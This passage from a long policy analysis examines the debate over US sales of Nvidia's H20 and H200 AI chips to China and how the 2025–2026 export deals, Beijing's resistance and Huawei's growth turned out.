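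Heim cited Volkswagen and Intel as precedents. Volkswagen made a lot of money selling cars in China for decades, but that did not stop the Chinese carmaker BYD. Intel may still sell its processors in China, but Beijing has told government offices to buy domestic ones, and Heim expected the same to happen with AI chips. He said he didn't know Intel's sales figures but was "pretty confident" they were falling.

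The Volkswagen example is a fair answer to the claim that foreign sales prevent a domestic rival from emerging, but it doesn't test whether software keeps customers loyal. The iPhone, which Patel brought up, is a closer comparison because it has its own developers. Apple sold iPhones in China for years, and Chinese phone makers still flourished. Either side could cite Intel. Schneider put China's share of Intel's revenue at 35%. If that is roughly right, Chinese customers kept buying American chips while Beijing was trying to replace them. None of these cases shows how fast Chinese rivals would have grown without foreign competition. Heim himself conceded that selling American chips might delay Huawei "to some degree".

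Sacks preferred the precedent of 5G mobile networks, where he thought the United States had already lost to Huawei. Huang blamed US policy for pushing American companies out of telecoms. But Huawei had plenty of network equipment to export, whereas it can't yet meet demand for AI chips at home. Patel added that Huawei's exports would have to compete with Nvidia's newest chips, which use far more advanced manufacturing. The 5G comparison may become more relevant if Huawei solves its supply problem.

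### Would Washington gain leverage?

Miller thought people who expect leverage have chipmaking equipment in mind. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print very fine circuits on silicon. A country that relies on imported machines might need a decade to develop its own. But China already has a substitute for the H20, though it is worse and in short supply.

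An H20 also keeps working after Washington bans the next shipment, so a ban only stops the buyer from getting newer chips. That is still a serious threat, because AI chips improve so fast that Heim expected nobody to be talking about H20s in five or six years. But when Washington carries out the threat, as it had already done once in April 2025, it gives every Chinese customer another reason to move to Huawei.

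Any leverage would last only as long as China had trouble making good chips of its own, and controls on chipmaking equipment help prolong that difficulty. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, agreed with Huang about selling chips but thought the government should restrict the equipment, which is also easier to track. Heim opposed the H20 sales but said he would be far angrier about sales of EUV machines. The dependency argument makes most sense if chip sales are combined with strict equipment controls. Alperovitch said in December that he was hearing of discussions about relaxing those controls, which would undermine the argument.

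### Obsolete but addictive

Sacks called the H20 a "deprecated chip", as Lowe reported in *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (2025), and Trump called it obsolete. Such a chip could still fit Lutnick's plan, which was to get China addicted to chips well behind Nvidia's best but ahead of Huawei's. Trump's other claim, that Huawei had a chip that did the same thing, is harder to reconcile with that plan because it leaves CUDA as the only reason to buy American.

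The bigger problem is that the qualities that make the H20 attractive also make it useful to Chinese AI companies. Patel asked Huang how Nvidia could win in China by having better chips if China would do just as well without them. Huang replied that people who can't get the better product take the only one available. That explains why a ban helps Huawei, but it also implies that a ban leaves Chinese labs with worse chips, which is what the critics want.

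The critics also disagree with each other about how long China will depend on American chips. Alperovitch said Huawei would eventually catch up, and that subsidies would even put China ahead in total computing power. John Moolenaar, the chair of the House China committee, wrote that Chinese developers would have no viable alternative to American chips "for the foreseeable future", and McGuire's production figures support his view. Moolenaar's forecast implies that this dependence could give the United States leverage for years, while Alperovitch's implies that a ban would only delay China's progress.

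Heim's view is the most consistent. He expected Huawei to improve but thought the gap would stay very large over the next several years, when AI might matter most. H20 sales would then help China while Huawei was weak, and China would stop depending on them once Huawei was strong. This is an objection to the sales only if AI proves decisive soon, and Heim said he was "pretty uncertain" about that. If AI doesn't prove decisive in the next four or five years, he granted, the United States could sell the chips, take the money and stop later.

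### Would chip sales make a war over Taiwan less likely?

Thompson had another reason for selling. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and he argued that a China that depends on TSMC's chips is less likely to invade. In the passage Schneider read out, Thompson complained that people in this debate treat every country except the United States as "mere props".

Schneider thought access to AI chips would be "about the 12th thing" on a Chinese leader's mind, after the state of the Chinese army, politics in Beijing and Taipei, and whether the United States and Japan would fight. He also used Thompson's complaint against him, arguing that a China with a will of its own would find ways to work with fewer chips, as DeepSeek's engineers did, rather than start a world war over a shortage. He added that an American lead in AI chips might deter an invasion of Taiwan if it gave American and Taiwanese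 forces a military advantage.

Heim and Schneider both accepted Thompson's argument "on the margin", and Miller's reply suggests that H20 sales would add little to China's dependence on Taiwan. Most of the advanced chips China gets from Taiwan are for phones and PCs. Chinese companies can still order those from TSMC, so China would depend heavily on Taiwan even without H20s.

### Renting computing power instead

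"You don't need chips in your basement to run them," Heim said. His alternative to selling chips was to rent out computing power from data centres in the United States or the Gulf, where access could be cut off.

Renting would also keep some of the most sensitive work off American chips. Alperovitch argued that Chinese intelligence agencies can't put classified data on a public cloud in Malaysia, but can take over chips that private companies hold in China. Schneider guessed that training models in Malaysia was only "10%-annoying" for a Chinese company, so it seemed to him that China would want the chips at home mainly to control sensitive work.

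Rented chips run CUDA too, so Chinese developers would keep using it. Renting also gives Washington more leverage than selling does, because it can cut off access overnight. But that risk gives Chinese companies even more reason to prepare for a cutoff, and probably makes them less willing to depend on the United States.

Heim called this "perfectly legal" when he proposed it in August 2025, but Washington has since tightened the rules. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS said that exporters needed a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad, but it did not require legitimate data centre operators to stop their existing work. BIS (2026) said that a new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around export restrictions.

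Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed in teraFLOPS multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800 (989 × 16), so about 760 H100s would reach the threshold. Linked data centres count as one. Data centres already above it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts American-owned users.

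The threshold is less than a thousandth of the computing power that Chinese companies reportedly rent abroad, so the rule should catch most large rentals. It doesn't ban them, so Washington could still carry out Heim's plan by granting licences, but Chinese companies can no longer count on renting as an easy substitute for buying.

### A limit that rises with Huawei's chips

Moolenaar proposed a compromise in a letter to Lutnick on 25 August 2025. He accepted that chip sales could keep China reliant on American hardware, but objected to choosing the chips by comparing them with America's best, because Nvidia's fourth-best chip gets better every year, whether or not Huawei's chips do. Heim had the same worry about Trump's idea of selling a newer chip with 30–50% of its performance removed. He said chips improve so quickly that the weakened chip would still be two or three times as good as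 Huawei's.

Under Moolenaar's plan, American companies could sell China chips that were at most slightly better than the best China could make in commercial quantities. BIS would set the limit from a yearly intelligence assessment, using processing performance, performance density, connection speed and memory bandwidth. It would also refuse licences for sales that would take China's total computing power, including that from Chinese-made chips, above 10% of America's. Cloud customers would face the same chip limit, and providers would verify their identities, log their work and keep out military users and anyone training a frontier model.

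American companies would get priority for scarce chips. Alperovitch supported a bill with the same aim, the GAIN Act, and said Huang had killed it. The concern about scarcity matters less for the H20s Nvidia already had in stock because, according to finance chief Colette Kress, the chip had no market outside China.

Moolenaar's plan might not have stopped the H20. The chip has more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C but far less computing speed, so the answer depends on what counts as slightly better. The 10% cap might not have stopped it either, because Moolenaar didn't say how to measure total computing power. If BIS counted only FLOPS, H20s would use up little of the allowance relative to the inference capacity they add, which would repeat the weakness of the 2023 limits.

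The cap would also leave little room, so BIS would need a good estimate of Huawei's output. In December Schneider cited an Institute for Progress estimate that the United States and its allies had about 13 times China's computing power, which means China's was nearly 8% of theirs and a higher percentage of America's alone. Moolenaar's letter relied on the Commerce Department's upper estimate of Huawei's output for 2025, which was probably far too low.

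## What happened after the deal: sales, Beijing's response and Huawei's growth, 2025 to 2026

Nvidia sold hardly any H20s after the deal, mainly because the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying them. On ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider described the warnings issued by mid-August. A week after the 15 July 2025 news that sales could resume, China's Ministry of State Security published a notice about spying through foreign-made chips. About ten days later, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, summoned Nvidia's representatives and accused the company of building in a kill switch that could disable the chips remotely. Nvidia denied it. A Chinese cybersecurity firm then published a widely read report on possible backdoors, and on 9 August state television said the H20 might already have them.

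State media also called the chip bad for the environment. China's planning agency wanted 0.5 teraFLOPS of computing speed per watt, and the H20 delivers 0.37. Lennart Heim thought the complaint was fair for training but not for inference, where he said the H20 was far more efficient than any Huawei chip.

Chris Miller offered three explanations for the campaign and thought all of them might be true. The security services could be genuinely worried, because Congress was discussing the Chip Security Act, which would require chips to report their location. Huawei's allies could be trying to protect its sales. Or Beijing could be pressing Nvidia to lobby Washington for something else, such as high-bandwidth memory. Heim thought the Chinese had misread the bill, which was meant to catch chips smuggled through places like Malaysia and Singapore. Schneider suspected that Beijing was partly bluffing,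 because if it said it didn't want the chips, selling them would look like less of a concession and Washington could approve the sales more easily.

### H20 sales after the deal

If Beijing was bluffing, it kept doing so even though this somewhat hurt its own companies. It warned state-linked firms not to buy Nvidia products, according to Quartz's *Nvidia has been basically wiped out in China*. In August 2025, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, thought the company might ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the autumn quarter. That November, she told investors that H20 sales were about $50 million. At $12,000 each, that is roughly 4,000 chips, compared with the million Heim had feared. The US government's 15% share would have been about $7.5 million.

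In October 2025 Jensen Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had gone from 95% to zero, according to Fortune's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* (2025). "In all of our forecasts, we assume zero for China," Quartz quoted him as saying, and he added that any sales there would be a bonus. He again put the share at zero in a May 2026 interview, covered in Tech Newsday's *Nvidia says its China AI chip market share has dropped to zero* (2026).

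The starting figure is doubtful, because BGR's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims The Company Now Has 'Zero Percent'* puts Nvidia's former share at around 70%, and Huang had earlier said it had fallen to 50% under the restrictions. The figure of zero is more believable, but it covers only new sales. Chinese companies still had the roughly one million H20s they had bought before the ban, and others kept getting Nvidia chips through smugglers.

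### The H200

In December 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a 25% cut. The H200 has the computing speed of an H100, nearly seven times that of an H20. In January 2026, the United States began reviewing H200 applications case by case, subject to security conditions.

The government's 25% cut is a tariff, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they enter the United States, where the tariff applies, before going on to China. This cut has a stronger legal basis than the one in the H20 deal because it is formally a charge on an import, not on an export licence.

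Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies by May, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing took longer. In July, Chinese officials told companies they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should prioritise Chinese chips for inference. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) summarises The Information's report on this guidance.

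That guidance excluded the H20 because Beijing wanted to reserve inference, the chip's one strength, for Chinese chips. Beijing was willing to import the more powerful chip because Chinese companies had no good substitute for it.

ByteDance and Tencent took the first deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the US licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most of these had to stay outside the mainland. Many ended up in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the power to run them. AsiaOne reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting there by early November, while several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

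The 600,000 chips that Beijing was leaving in storage had about four times the combined computing speed of the million H20s that Heim had worried about. They also had about two-thirds of the combined computing speed of all the chips Huawei was expected to make in 2026.

On 17 November Kress, then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter ending 25 October. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion that quarter, so these sales made up just over 2% of it. The tariff on the chips would have been up to $600 million, depending on how customs valued them.

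Most of the Hong Kong stockpile can't be part of the $2.4 billion, because that would make each chip worth only $4,000. An eight-chip H200 server cost about 2 million yuan in China in autumn 2025, or very roughly $37,000 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy around 65,000 chips, which fits reports that several companies got 10,000 each.

Kress also said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's limits on imports and pressure in Washington are both possible reasons. Harvey Jones, the new chair of Nvidia's board, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

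Huang had resigned the week before and returned as chief executive on 23 November. It is unclear whether his return will revive the sales. When he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, senators from both parties asked him about chips smuggled into China and about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Their questioning is not a promising sign for a new round of licences.

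### What Chinese companies wanted, and what Huawei sold

Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia chips. By the end of October 2026 the price of an H200 server on the unofficial market had tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan. A Reuters review, described in AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026), found more than US$3 billion of Chinese computing projects planned around restricted Nvidia processors, some in remote western provinces.

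ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules. At list price, these orders were worth over $35 billion, more than twice the value of the H20 orders the same three companies had placed by April 2025. The cards may not be delivered, since Beijing could hold them back too. If they arrive, they could provide much of the inference capacity that the H20 would have. If the RTX Pro 5500 comes close to the 1.4 TB/s that Heim gave as the limit for licence-free chips, 3 million of them would have about as much total bandwidth as a million H20s. They would be less convenient to use, because a large model would have to be spread over more cards.

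Huawei's revenue from AI chips was about $7.5 billion in 2025 and was expected to reach $12 billion in 2026. This is fast growth, but the extra $4.5 billion would replace only a small part of what Nvidia lost. Demand for H20s was running at about $28 billion a year when the ban came, and the gap is large even if stockpiling inflated that pace.

Huawei's growth also doesn't show how much it gained from Nvidia's absence. Its chip output was expected to nearly double in 2026, and chips were so scarce in China that it could probably have sold most of that output even if Nvidia had been competing. Having the market to itself may have let Huawei charge more and plan further ahead, but the revenue figures don't distinguish those gains from the effect of higher production.

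There is better evidence of a change in software. DeepSeek had earlier failed to train a model on Huawei chips. In December 2026, it said Huawei's Ascend 950 was already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. DeepSeek published its code for running models on Ascends, so other companies that use the chips can benefit from its work. Huang had warned about this, although DeepSeek was also doing what Beijing had told companies to do by running its models on Chinese chips.

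### How the August 2025 predictions turned out

Schneider got the most important prediction wrong. He said on ChinaTalk that the Chinese warnings wouldn't stop Alibaba from buying the chips, but Alibaba and the other big customers largely didn't buy H20s. He had some reason to expect that they would, because Chinese companies had ignored the energy guidance and, by Heim's account, were buying H20s by the million. Prices and orders in 2026 support his claim that demand for the chips was "not going anywhere", but he was wrong to think that demand would outweigh the government's objections.

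He was right when he said in August 2025 that Nvidia would be "just fine" without another $10 billion of sales in China. Nvidia reported total revenue of $115.8 billion for the autumn quarter of 2026, double the figure of a year earlier.

Heim said that Nvidia's share in China would "potentially" fall even if Washington allowed the sales, and it did. He was reasoning from Intel, which Beijing had pushed out of government offices, and that precedent suggested a much slower decline. Nvidia's sales of new AI chips there collapsed within months, and private companies stopped buying too.

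Heim's larger fear, that a million H20s would greatly increase China's inference capacity, mostly did not come true. The H200s that reached China, if there were about 65,000, had as much computing speed as more than 400,000 H20s but only as much memory bandwidth as about 80,000. They therefore gave China some help with training, which the original controls were meant to prevent, but much less inference capacity than Heim had warned about.

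Miller came closest to anticipating what happened. He raised the possibility that Nvidia would win approval from Washington but not from Beijing, which he said "wouldn't be a very attractive endpoint." That happened with the H20, and again with most of the H200s.

### Did the controls backfire?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company dominated the Chinese market until Washington restricted its products, leaving Chinese companies no choice but to turn to Huawei. In a May 2026 interview, he said that "conceding an entire market the size of China" probably made little strategic sense, Tech Newsday reported.

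Critics of the sales, by contrast, took the same events as evidence that Beijing was never going to let its AI industry depend on an American supplier. Heim had said that Beijing would build its own chip industry whatever Washington did. Beijing then turned down H20s that its companies could legally have bought, and left hundreds of thousands of H200s in Hong Kong even though those companies were short of computing power.

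The sales figures fit both accounts. The Chinese campaign came three months after the April ban, so Huang can say that the ban convinced Beijing it couldn't rely on American chips, while the critics can say it only gave Beijing an excuse to do what it already wanted to do. China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal in its Made in China 2025 plan, released in 2015, long before the first AI chip controls, but it had still put up with imports of Nvidia's chips.

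Deciding between them would require evidence of how Beijing behaved when it had no reason to expect a cutoff, and there has been no such period since October 2022. The closest is early 2024 to April 2025, when Nvidia could sell the H20 without a licence and Chinese companies bought it in large numbers. Even then, Washington was blocking faster chips and considering a ban on the H20. The energy guidance would suggest that Beijing was already turning against the H20 if it came before the ban, but Heim dated it to "April or May" 2025, which is too close to the ban to tell.

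The choices of Chinese companies don't settle the question either, because Beijing held back their purchases. If they had been free to buy H20s in autumn 2025 and had chosen Ascends instead, that would have been good evidence that the ban had ended their preference for Nvidia. Their orders for RTX cards suggest that they still wanted Nvidia's hardware after three years of controls and a sudden ban. This counts against Huang's claim that the controls drove them away, but also against critics who said they could leave CUDA in days or weeks.

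The evidence is clearer that Howard Lutnick's plan to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology needed Beijing's cooperation, and that by the time he announced it, Beijing was no longer willing to let Chinese companies decide for themselves whether to buy the chips. Even if Huang is right that the controls were a mistake in 2022, the H20 deal may have come too late to undo their effects.

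### Schneider's doubts about the chip debate

In April 2026, after Huang's interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Schneider asked in ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh*, "Are AI chip exports a red herring?" He argued that Washington can influence both how many chips China buys and how many it makes, but that nearly all the controversy had been about the buying. Chinese chip and memory makers, he said, couldn't produce even their present "meager amounts" without foreign chipmaking equipment that the United States could control.

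The administration had done almost nothing about this. It had hinted at controls on the machines' subsystems in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, but none followed. It also dropped the Affiliates Rule after Beijing tightened its controls on rare earths. Schneider put more hope in Congress and the MATCH Act, a bill that would apply equipment controls to China as a whole instead of to named companies. It would also cover the servicing of machines already installed there, and give allies a deadline to adopt similar rules before Washington used its own law to restrict their companies' sales. He thought a law might be less likely than a presidential order to provoke another fight over rare earths, because Trump could tell Xi that the decision wasn't his.

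He also thought American cloud companies and AI labs had nothing to gain from AI chip sales to China, which benefit Nvidia and AMD, and that only the toolmakers and China gained from equipment sales. He was surprised that more of the industry didn't support limits set by Congress, and attributed some of the silence to fear that Nvidia would give its critics fewer chips. Huang had told Patel that Nvidia didn't do this.

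Schneider still cared about chip sales. Huang had played down the danger of Chinese military hackers using Nvidia chips by saying, "They have plenty of compute already." Schneider replied that armed forces, like everyone else, find uses for more computing power. H200 prices tripled later that year, which suggests that Chinese companies, at least, wanted more computing power than they had.

Events since April partly support his emphasis on equipment. Beijing showed that it could refuse American chips, though with some drawbacks, but its chipmakers still need foreign machines. But equipment controls would probably take years to have their full effect, though ending servicing might reduce output sooner. The H200s already in Hong Kong would add computing speed equal to about eight months of Huawei's 2026 output if Beijing let them in and someone found the power to run them.
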